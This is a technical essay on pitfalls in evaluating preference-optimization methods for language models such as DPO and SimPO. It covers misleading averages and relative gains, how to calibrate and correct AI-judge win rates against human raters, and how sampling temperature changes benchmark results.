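| Summary | γ-PO | LarPO on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative gain (the headline) | 4.4% | 38.9% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 4.3% | 35.0% |
| Gain in the mean score | 3.3% | 31.8% |
| Mean difference | 1.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Smallest and largest difference | −0.4 and 4.9 points | 0.8 and 16.4 points |

### Averages that hide losses

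Averaging more carefully doesn't help when the tasks measure different abilities. Meng and colleagues tested their Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 models on six tasks with checkable answers, including GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Task | Before SimPO | After SimPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.06 | 66.51 | −0.55 |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.01 | 66.64 | +5.63 |
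| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.57 | 78.97 | +0.40 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.66 | 63.86 | +12.20 |
| Winograd (common sense) | 74.35 | 74.74 | +0.39 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 68.69 | 55.65 | −13.04 |
| Average | 66.89 | 67.73 | +0.84 |

The average rises slightly because the gain on TruthfulQA almost cancels the loss on GSM8K. The average over the five tasks other than TruthfulQA falls by 1.43 points. Over all six tasks, the mean relative gain is 2.3% and the geometric mean rises by 1.5%. A user who needs the model for arithmetic could not tell from any of these figures that its error rate there has risen from 31% to 44%.

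Models with similar averages can also differ widely on individual benchmarks. KTO, another older method in the same table, averages 67.91, within 0.2 points of SimPO, but its GSM8K score of 66.41 is nearly 11 points higher than SimPO's.

Meng and colleagues reported results for every task, listed the drop in mathematics among the paper's limitations and noted that DPO had the same problem. After users reported worse performance on mathematics and general knowledge, they trained the model again at lower learning rates and tested it on versions of GSM8K and MMLU from another evaluation suite, ZeroEval.

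| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.000001 (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000001 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.1 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 19.6. A plain average of the three columns is 55.3 for the released model and 55.4 for the untrained one, which makes it look as if training changed almost nothing. SimPO avoided the trade-off when the starting model was Gemma 2, improving the chat scores while keeping performance on both tests.

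An average can also make one unusual result look like a broad improvement. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) adds a correction called RC to several methods. With Mistral-7B, RC raised DPO's six-task average by 12.18 points, from 24.26 to 36.44. ARC alone accounted for just over half of the rise, going from 22.70 to 60.92, and ARC and two other tasks together accounted for 99%. Scores on the remaining three barely changed, and one of them, MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, fell from 2.93 to 2.70.

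On those three tasks, uncorrected DPO scored exactly the same as DDRO, another method in the table, which scored zero on both mathematics tests. This match suggests that something went badly wrong in DPO's training or evaluation. The correction may well have fixed the problem, but in that case the average gain measures recovery from a failure. The same correction raised the average by only 0.01 points for SimPO and 0.39 points for CPO, neither of which had such a failure.

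*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses small models to label preference data for larger ones. With OPT models, its version of DPO has the best average win rate over three datasets, 56.3% compared with 54.0% for the runner-up, but it comes first on only one of them, by 7.3 percentage points. The paper summarizes its results as a "4.7% average WR improvement", which could mean percentage points or a relative gain.

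### Scores near zero or near a ceiling

Relative gains are useful when scores are very low. A rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from 50% to 52% are both 2 points, but the first doubles the number of wins. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports that three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.71% to 45.32%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.77% to 18.44%. Llama gained more points (13.6 versus 11.7), but Mistral gained far more in relative terms (172% versus 43%) and in log-odds (1.14 versus 0.58).

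Llama improved more in the number of prompts it wins, but Mistral's strength against that opponent probably increased more. The log-odds scale supports the conclusion about Mistral without relying on a small denominator alone, since one percentage point is worth about 0.21 in log-odds near a win rate of 5% and 0.04 near 50%.

When success rates are near 100%, the relative change in failures is more useful than the relative change in successes. Raising the success rate from 95% to 97% is a relative gain of only 2.1%, but it removes 40% of the failures.

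Low starting scores also make relative gains unstable. On Arena-Hard, SimPO raised Mistral-Base's score from 1.3% to 16.6%, almost 13 times the starting score. The 95% interval for the starting score is 0.9% to 1.8%, so that uncertainty alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 9 to 18. Over the same interval, the absolute gain varies only from 14.8 to 15.7 percentage points.

A relative gain should be reported with both original scores, the difference in points and the name of the baseline method. An average should be reported with its formula, the number of results in it and the individual results, so that readers can see where the method did worse. *RePO* (2025) reports a lead of 0.2 to 2.8 points over the best older method on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and gives relative improvements over DPO and SimPO separately.

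*AdaDPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO, otherwise reports its results well. It gives the new method's best AlpacaEval 2 scores, 48.3% length-controlled and 46.1% raw, but also reports that DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 42.9% to AdaDPO's 41.5%. It includes the average answer lengths and the 95% intervals, 41.1–44.6% for DPO and 39.7–43.1% for AdaDPO, so a reader can see how small the differences are. It also draws no conclusion from a 0.02-point lead on MT-Bench.

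## Combining AI judges with human raters

Papers on preference optimization often report an AI judge's verdicts in the main table, add a small human study on one task, and then say that people and the judge agree. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a similar routine in AI evaluation generally. Researchers compare a judge with experts on a convenience sample, take good agreement as a reason to use the judge alone, and leave the human ratings out of the final analysis. But good agreement doesn't show how inaccurate a particular win rate is, or whether the judge is biased toward one of the methods being compared.

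### The human study in the DPO paper

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compute win rates on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying to a user's message. Their human study covered only the summaries. It compared each of three models with a model trained using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. To cover a range of quality, they chose the DPO model, the SFT model, and the same PPO model sampled at a high temperature, which made its summaries much worse.

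The raters were 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students at Stanford, who each received 25 comparisons. Two people judged each pair in the DPO and high-temperature PPO comparisons, and one person judged each SFT pair. The researchers dropped ties, which made up about 1% of the judgments.

GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. The "simple" prompt used the raters' question of which summary better covers the most important points. The "concise" prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details.

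| | DPO | SFT model | PPO, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 concise | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 simple | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement, people and GPT-4 concise | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement, people and GPT-4 simple | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, two people | 65% | – | 87% |

The table supports Rafailov and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but it also shows that agreement is a poor guide to the accuracy of a win rate. In the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often under the simple prompt, yet it gave DPO a win rate of only 47% against PPO, while people put DPO ahead. Errors that favour opposite sides cancel out, so a judge that makes fewer errors can still produce a less accurate win rate if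 most of them favour the same side.

The researchers used the concise prompt for their main summarization results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. This was sensible, but they used the same human judgments to help choose the prompt and to validate it, so it probably matches human raters somewhat less closely on new pairs than these results suggest.

The human result of 58% is uncertain. Most of the DPO pairs had two human raters, so the 272 judgments are not independent. Allowing for this, the 95% interval is roughly 51% to 65%.

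The study didn't test the judge on dialogue, where it could make different mistakes. In one example from the paper, a user asks for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answers nine in a long, rambling reply, while the dataset's preferred answer is "11". GPT-4 chose "11" and called it accurate, an error the paper points out.

### Public votes on SimPO's model

Meng and colleagues relied on automated metrics while developing their models, then submitted the best one, Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, to Chatbot Arena to see whether real users agreed. It ranked 25th on 16 September 2024, the highest of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, the starting model, ranked 36th.

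This is good evidence that the extra training made the model more appealing to people who had no connection with the project. It isn't evidence that SimPO beats DPO, because the researchers submitted only the SimPO model. For the DPO-trained Gemma, they report automated scores:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| Trained with DPO | 67.8% | 58.9% |
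| Trained with SimPO (submitted) | 72.4% | 59.1% |

DPO achieved 78% of SimPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 99% of its gain on Arena-Hard, so a DPO-trained model might have risen almost as far in the rankings. To compare the methods, the researchers would have had to submit both models.

### Misleading combinations

A table can be misleading when some rows contain human results and others AI results. In the DPO study, people put DPO 15 points ahead of the SFT model, and GPT-4 with the concise prompt put it 22 points ahead. A table with the human figure for DPO and the GPT-4 figure for the SFT model would show a lead of 26 points.

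Pooling human and GPT-4 verdicts causes a similar problem if the proportions vary. The SFT model would score 37.5% if half of the verdicts came from GPT-4, but 33.1% if 90% did, a difference of 4.4 points with no change in the model.

Human raters and the AI judge may also evaluate different comparisons. The main summarization results in the DPO paper compare each model's summaries with human-written ones, but the human study compares model summaries with PPO's. The sampling temperatures also differ for some models. The human study therefore tests GPT-4 as a judge of summaries, but it doesn't directly check the win rates in the main results.

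High agreement can simply mean that the pairs were easy. People preferred the opponent's summary in 83% of the comparisons with high-temperature PPO, so a judge that always chose the opponent would have agreed with them 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Here $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their win rates but chose independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These values follow from the paper's rounded percentages:

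| Comparison | Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | People and GPT-4 concise | 67% | 51% | 0.33 |
| DPO | Two people | 65% | 51% | 0.28 |
| SFT model | People and GPT-4 concise | 79% | 53% | 0.56 |
| PPO, high temperature | People and GPT-4 concise | 85% | 75% | 0.40 |
| PPO, high temperature | Two people | 87% | 72% | 0.54 |

For high-temperature PPO, GPT-4 and a second person have almost the same raw agreement rates, but after the adjustment GPT-4 looks noticeably worse. In the DPO comparison, the human baseline makes GPT-4's 67% agreement rate look better, because two people agreed only 65% of the time.

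Researchers can label more of the difficult cases, as long as the analysis corrects for the oversampling. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, two AI judges scored 3,000 responses and agreed on 91.6% of them. One of the paper's authors then labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements, without seeing the judges' verdicts. With the two groups reweighted to their true frequencies, the human labels matched the main judge 91.4% of the time. Without reweighting, the figure would have been about 77%. This design uses human effort well, but with only one rater, there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare with the 91.4%.

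### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the judge like an imperfect medical test. Let $\theta$ be the win rate that people would give. Suppose the judge recognizes a true win with probability $q_1$ and a true loss with probability $q_0$. The judge's reported wins are then a mixture of true wins that it recognizes and true losses that it mistakes for wins:

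$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is. It requires $q_0+q_1>1$, meaning the judge does better than chance. If both probabilities are 0.7 and the judge's labels give a win rate of 60%, the corrected rate is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. This matches a direct count. In 100 prompts with 75 true wins, the judge would on average label 52.5 of the wins correctly and 7.5 of the 25 losses as wins, for a total of 60.

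If the judge has the same error rates for every method, the errors shrink the gaps between methods but don't change their order. With both probabilities at 0.7, a true gap of 10 points looks like 4. But if the error rates differ between methods, the order can flip:

| | True win rate | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 56% |
| Method B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 60% |

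This could happen if method B writes in a style that leads the judge to accept more of its bad answers. Correcting each row with its own error rates restores the true win rates. Correcting both rows with error rates pooled from the two methods gives about 52% for A and 58% for B, which is still the wrong order.

The DPO study suggests that such differences are realistic. If each human judgment counts as the truth, the published percentages imply these rates for GPT-4 with the concise prompt:

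| | True wins recognized ($q_1$) | True losses recognized ($q_0$) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68% | 65% |
| SFT model | 63% | 91% |
| PPO, high temperature | 41% | 94% |

These error rates are rough estimates from small samples, and some of the "errors" are ordinary human disagreement. But the rates clearly change with the models that GPT-4 compares. Correcting the SFT model's 32% win rate with DPO's error rates would give about −7%, while human raters gave it 43%.

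Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six older models, using human votes from Chatbot Arena as the truth. They labelled 10% of the data to estimate the judge's error rates and repeated the experiment with 100 random splits. This table shows how often the scores put all six models in the same order as people did:

| Judge | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
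| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of the data labelled | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped with the two judges that misordered the models most often. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already good, and the correction made it worse until the researchers used more human labels. The correction removes bias but adds noise, and with few labels the noise can do more damage than the bias.

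### Calibration error in the interval

A confidence interval for the corrected win rate has to include uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates as well as in its win rate. With $n$ judged prompts and a separate calibration set that contains $m_1$ true wins and $m_0$ true losses, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

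More AI verdicts shrink only the first term in the numerator. The other two terms depend on human labels, and the denominator magnifies all three when the judge is weak. The published interval is calculated after adding one success and one failure to each calibration count, which makes it more reliable with small samples.

Suppose the judge reports a win rate of 60% on 805 prompts, and people label 200 calibration examples, half of them true wins. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

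| $q_0$ and $q_1$ | Corrected win rate | With 805 AI verdicts | With unlimited AI verdicts | 200 human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75.0% | 10.0 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 62.5% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The researchers would do much better to ignore the weaker judge and calculate the win rate from 200 human verdicts. If the two probabilities are equal, this correction can beat human labels alone only when both exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited AI verdicts. None of the seven judges in Lee and colleagues' main Chatbot Arena test met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparison was easier.

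In the tests with six Arena models, the intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to distinguish DPO from SimPO in most experiments.

The method assumes that human verdicts are correct once any disagreement has been resolved, and that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration and test data. The true win rate can differ between the two. The DPO study gives a reason to doubt that the error rates match when the calibration data come from other models, because close pairs are harder to judge than lopsided ones. The basic formula also covers only wins and losses, so including ties requires a larger table of error rates and more labels.

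### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the same bias without estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$. People label a random sample of the prompts that the judge has already scored. The average difference between the human and AI scores on that sample then corrects the AI score on the full set:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{\text{AI}} + \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} \big(s_i^{\text{human}} - \lambda s_i^{\text{AI}}\big)$$

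$N$ is the total number of prompts and $n_h$ the number with human labels. Suppose the judge gives a model 60% on all 805 prompts. On a random 100 of them, the judge gives it 62% and people give it 55%, a gap of 7 points. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 60 − 7, or 53%. With $\lambda=0$, it is the human result, 55%. PPI++, a refinement of this method, estimates the best $\lambda$ from the data, giving an inaccurate judge less influence.

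To compare two methods, people should label both methods' responses to the same randomly chosen prompts. In the earlier example where the order flipped, they would find that the judge scores method A 4 points too low and method B 10 points too high, and correcting for those errors would restore the right order.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows why ordinary agreement statistics can't replace this correction. In one example, six AI judges graded 860 student essays on four topics. Their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters, which is commonly classed as "substantial" agreement. A test on the AI scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). The human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected analysis, which used 30 human labels per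 topic (p = 0.31).

In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9 on several common measures, probably because an accurate judge has little random noise, so even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant. Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated comparison of two writing styles, a judge biased toward long answers scored the two almost equally, although the concise style was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. Correcting the judge's scores with fifteen human labels per style gave an estimate of 1.43 points in the example shown, but across 60 random samples the correction changed the verdict only about 63% of the time.

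Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled examples have a different true win rate from the test data, as may happen when a team reuses an old calibration set. Their own estimator can remain unbiased in that case. But researchers comparing two new methods can label a random sample of the answers they report results on. Prediction-powered inference is then usually the safer choice, because random sampling guarantees its main assumption and researchers don't have to assume that the judge makes the same errors on every pair of models.

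### How many human labels are needed

The value of an AI judge depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its scores and human scores. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would provide the same precision without a judge:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_h}{1-\rho^2(1-n_h/N)}$$

Kim derives an equivalent formula from missing-data theory and uses it to plan studies. With $\rho^2=0.7$, 65 human labels and 2,000 AI ratings are as informative as 200 human labels. Researchers need at least 60 human labels for that precision, however many AI ratings they add. With $\rho^2=0.1$, extra AI ratings hardly help. To match 100 human labels, researchers need 95 human labels if they have 200 AI ratings, and 92 if they have 400.

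Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, and advises against using a judge with a $\rho^2$ below 0.2. The percentages in the DPO study imply that GPT-4 with the concise prompt has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.11 in the DPO comparison, 0.33 in the SFT comparison and 0.16 in the high-temperature PPO comparison. At 0.11, adding unlimited GPT-4 verdicts to the 272 human judgments would give only about as much precision as 306 human judgments alone. Having several people rate each pair would probably raise the correlation by averaging out some of the human disagreement.

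Thirty labels are enough to apply the correction but far too few to detect the small gaps common in this field. Detecting a 55% to 45% split in a head-to-head comparison takes about 783 human verdicts, by the same two-sided calculation as for AI verdicts. A judge with $\rho^2=0.4$ could reduce that to 470 at best. A 60% to 40% split takes about 194 human verdicts, which the same judge could reduce to 116 at best.

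Researchers can reduce the number of labels they need by sending people more of the cases on which the judge is unreliable, as long as they reweight the results. In Kim's calculations, this reduced the number of labels by up to 12.9% when the judge was much better on one type of item than another, but by only about 2% when the difference was moderate. For rankings of several models, *DIAL* (2026) combines the consensus of many AI judges with a small number of human comparisons. A ranking model fitted only to a few human comparisons often has no finite solution, and the AI consensus supplies the missing information. When AI verdicts are also scarce, an adaptive version uses the human comparisons to revise the consensus.

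### When a judge may replace raters

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether an AI judge can replace human raters. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the AI match the remaining people. It allows the AI to do slightly worse because AI labels are cheaper, and it corrects for testing against several people. If the AI passes against at least half of them, researchers may use it instead of human raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt.

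That test needs the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourced preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and measures how much agreement changes across the dataset. It repeats this on resampled data, and the AI passes if the results show with 95% confidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

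Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%) with a standard prompt and in 95 (47.3%) with the best of five prompts for each model. The second figure may be somewhat optimistic because each model had five chances to pass. The results depended mainly on the task, so a pass on summaries would not justify using the same judge for code or dialogue. The researchers also advise against using the test when chance-corrected human agreement is below 0.2, because the raters then share too little judgment for an AI to match.

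Calderon and colleagues say that researchers can rely on an AI's labels once it passes a replacement test, while Arawjo insists on a correction however closely the AI agrees with human raters. Arawjo's position is stronger for narrow comparisons between training methods. Both replacement tests measure whether an AI is about as good as a typical person, and a typical person makes many mistakes. Averaging over many raters partly cancels their mistakes, but a single judge biased towards long or heavily formatted answers makes the same mistake on every prompt and can favour the same method each time.

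## Sampling settings when models generate their answers

The same trained model can write much better or worse answers under different decoding settings. In the human study in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the PPO model sampled at a temperature of 1.0 won only 17% of comparisons against the same model sampled at 0. Changing the temperature had a much larger effect in that study than switching from PPO to DPO.

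### Temperature, truncation and length

At each step, a language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a logit. The temperature $T$ divides the logits before the software turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. Suppose model A gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while model B, after a different kind of training, gives them 90%, 8% and 2%.

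| Temperature | A, first word | A, second word | A, third word | B, first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.7% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 78.2% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% | 99.2% |
| 0.25 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 99.99% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the first word is the best choice, model B looks far better at a temperature of 1, slightly better at 0.25 and no better at 0. A training method that only doubled every logit would produce a model that writes at a temperature of 1 exactly as the original writes at 0.5. Researchers who compared the two models at the same temperature would credit the method with an improvement that anyone could get by changing the original model's temperature.

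Greedy decoding, which is what a temperature of 0 means in practice, always takes the most probable next token. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With $p=0.9$ and a temperature of 1, model A keeps two words, with probabilities of 66.7% and 33.3%, while model B keeps only one, so its output at this step is not random.

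A maximum length stops an answer after a fixed number of tokens. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) allows 1,024 tokens on AlpacaEval. A tighter limit would mainly hurt methods that write long answers. A limit of 512 tokens would cut off many of CPO's answers in SimPO's Mistral-Instruct experiment, which average about 800 tokens, assuming four characters per token.

Retries also affect scores. When an answer lacks a final result, *TUR-DPO* (2026) either samples again at a temperature of 0.3 or extracts the result by rule. This step raised exact-match accuracy by 2.1 points. The paper reports scores with and without it, which is good practice because a comparison is fair only if every method gets the same step.

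### How much training sharpens a model

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure sharpness with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. For an answer of $N$ tokens with total entropy $H$, it is

$$B = e^{H/N}$$

In the three-word example, the branching factor at a temperature of 1 is 2.5 for model A and 1.5 for model B.

In one publicly released series of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor on story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each lowered it further, to about 2.17. Iterative DPO, which collects new preferences on the updated model's answers, preserved more of the variety. The size of the effect depends on the model and the training recipe. In the OLMo-2 family, the DPO stage reduced the branching factor by 20.5% at 7 billion parameters and 25.6% at 13 billion. *Entropy Controllable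 Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a training setting that adjusts sharpness directly, so even two versions of DPO can suit different temperatures.

Yang and colleagues conclude that decoding settings barely affect models after this kind of training, with differences typically below 10%, but their results show a larger effect on small models. On science and mathematics questions, raising temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and top-p from 0.9 to 1.0 lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score from 78.5 to 75.9. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 63.0 to 50.5, a relative loss of 20%, and preference-optimization papers mostly use models of about 8B parameters.

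Changing the sampling settings can't easily restore variety that training has removed. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a Qwen3 model and found that all ten fell into one group of similar answers on 28.5% of questions. Nucleus sampling and a lower temperature raised that share to between 30.0% and 33.5%. But these settings narrow the distribution, so the experiment doesn't show whether a temperature above 1 would help.

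### The temperature sweep in the DPO paper

*Direct Preference Optimization* tested summaries of Reddit posts sampled at temperatures from 0 to 1, using GPT-4 to compare them with human-written ones. At a temperature of 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. The paper gives numerical win rates only for that temperature and plots the rest. The gap grows as the temperature rises, because PPO's win rate can fall to that of the base GPT-J model, which had no training on summaries, while DPO's falls much less.

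A paper that tested only at a temperature of 1 would have reported a much larger lead for DPO. The 4-point lead at temperature 0 better measures how the methods compare at their best, since both performed best at that setting. DPO's robustness to temperature is a separate advantage that matters mostly to people who want varied answers.

The researchers then tested the temperatures that had worked best on Reddit, 0 and 0.25, on news articles. DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries at 0 and 31% at 0.25, while PPO won 26% and 23%. DPO therefore led by 10 points at 0 and by 8 at 0.25.

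Later results on the Reddit task conflict on which method is more robust to temperature. In *β-DPO* (2024), standard DPO fell to 25% at a temperature of 1.0, while the paper's own variant stayed at 54%. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO improved at lower temperatures but PPO got worse, the reverse of PPO's behaviour in the original sweep. The paper says this is probably because PPO was trained on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0. Sensitivity to temperature therefore seems to depend on the training run and its settings as well as the method.

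A sweep can also reveal how unstable a small lead is. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) reports direct comparisons between DPO and its own variant, ODPO:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO's win rate over DPO | 51% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 57% |

The average is 53.6%, but a paper that reported only one column could have shown anything from a slight loss to a clear win. The results follow no smooth trend, so much of the variation is probably random error.

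### Greedy decoding or sampling

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 sampled runs at a temperature of 1.0. These are three of their models, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, greedy | AlpacaEval 2, sampled | Arena-Hard, greedy | Arena-Hard, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
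| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.8% | 29.2% | 23.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 19.1% | 23.7% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 15.4% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 12.6% |

On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 and Llama-3 are practically tied under greedy decoding, but Llama-3 leads by 2.3 points when both models sample. Most models did better with sampling on AlpacaEval 2 and with greedy decoding on Arena-Hard. Song and colleagues suggest this is because half of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve coding, where one badly sampled token can ruin an answer. However, *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found that some deterministic methods more elaborate than greedy decoding beat every sampling method on AlpacaEval.

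Sampling also adds noise. Across 16 runs on AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 points and a range of 2.8 points. Song and colleagues also tested the models that the SimPO team released and found that preference optimization reduced this variation on several benchmarks, including AlpacaEval.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* uses greedy decoding for every model to eliminate sampling noise, so that differences reflect what the models learned. This makes the evaluation easier to repeat, but it tests only one answer per prompt, and users who sample will often see others. Greedy decoding could also favor the trained models here, because they are compared with the base model before any preference training, and *A Thorough Examination* found that such models are more prone to repeating themselves under deterministic decoding.

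### SimPO's settings

Meng and colleagues used greedy decoding on Arena-Hard and sampling on AlpacaEval 2, with a temperature that depended on the starting model:

| Starting model | Temperature on AlpacaEval 2 | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 0.7 | settings for Zephyr-7B-beta |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.5 | settings for Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.9 | search with DPO over 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
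| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.9 | same value as Llama-3-Base |

Within each experiment, every method used the same temperature. If these temperatures favour any method, it is probably DPO, because the search used a DPO model, and Zephyr and the Snorkel model were both trained with DPO. SimPO still beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models, so a temperature chosen to suit SimPO does not plausibly explain its lead.

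The comparison is less fair to the older methods other than DPO, because nobody checked whether a temperature of 0.9 suited them. That was also the highest temperature in the search, so even DPO might do best at a higher one. Because the temperatures differ between starting models, the table is weak evidence of whether SimPO works better with Mistral or Llama.

Searching for a temperature with DPO alone was still a reasonable compromise. Testing five temperatures for all nine methods would have taken 45 evaluations per starting model, while this approach takes 13: five for DPO and one for each of the other eight methods. The researchers also disclosed the procedure, so readers can judge which methods it may have helped.

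### Two temperatures, six ways of producing answers

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared an SFT model with versions trained by PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. It also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers and a reward model picks one. All the models started from LLaMA-7B and generated answers at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0.

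Every method's answers were more diverse at temperature 1.0 than at 0.1. Diversity here is the average of three measures of how much 16 answers to one prompt differ. Factual accuracy did not decline at the higher temperature, but conciseness did. The conciseness score is the share of answers that an AI judge considers at least as concise as a reference answer, and it dropped most for best-of-16 (9.8 points) and KTO (6.1 points). A comparison at 1.0 would therefore make these two methods look wordier relative to the others than a comparison at 0.1 would.

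Temperature also changed some of the safety comparisons. At a temperature of 0.1, best-of-16 answered 13.3% of harmful requests, compared with 7.4% for ORPO. At 1.0, the figures were 8.0% and 8.5%, so ORPO no longer did better. This is probably because 16 answers sampled at 0.1 are nearly identical, so the reward model has little to choose from.

DPO and PPO changed order on another measure, the average drop in score from familiar prompts to a set of multi-step instructions. PPO dropped 6.2 points and DPO 7.9 at 0.1, while PPO dropped 7.9 and DPO 4.7 at 1.0.

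### Sharing the random numbers

Two models at the same temperature can still have different luck. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, remove some of that luck by giving both models the same random numbers. Their sampler draws a random value $u_i$ for each token from a distribution called the Gumbel and picks

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i\,\big(\log p_i + u_i\big)$$

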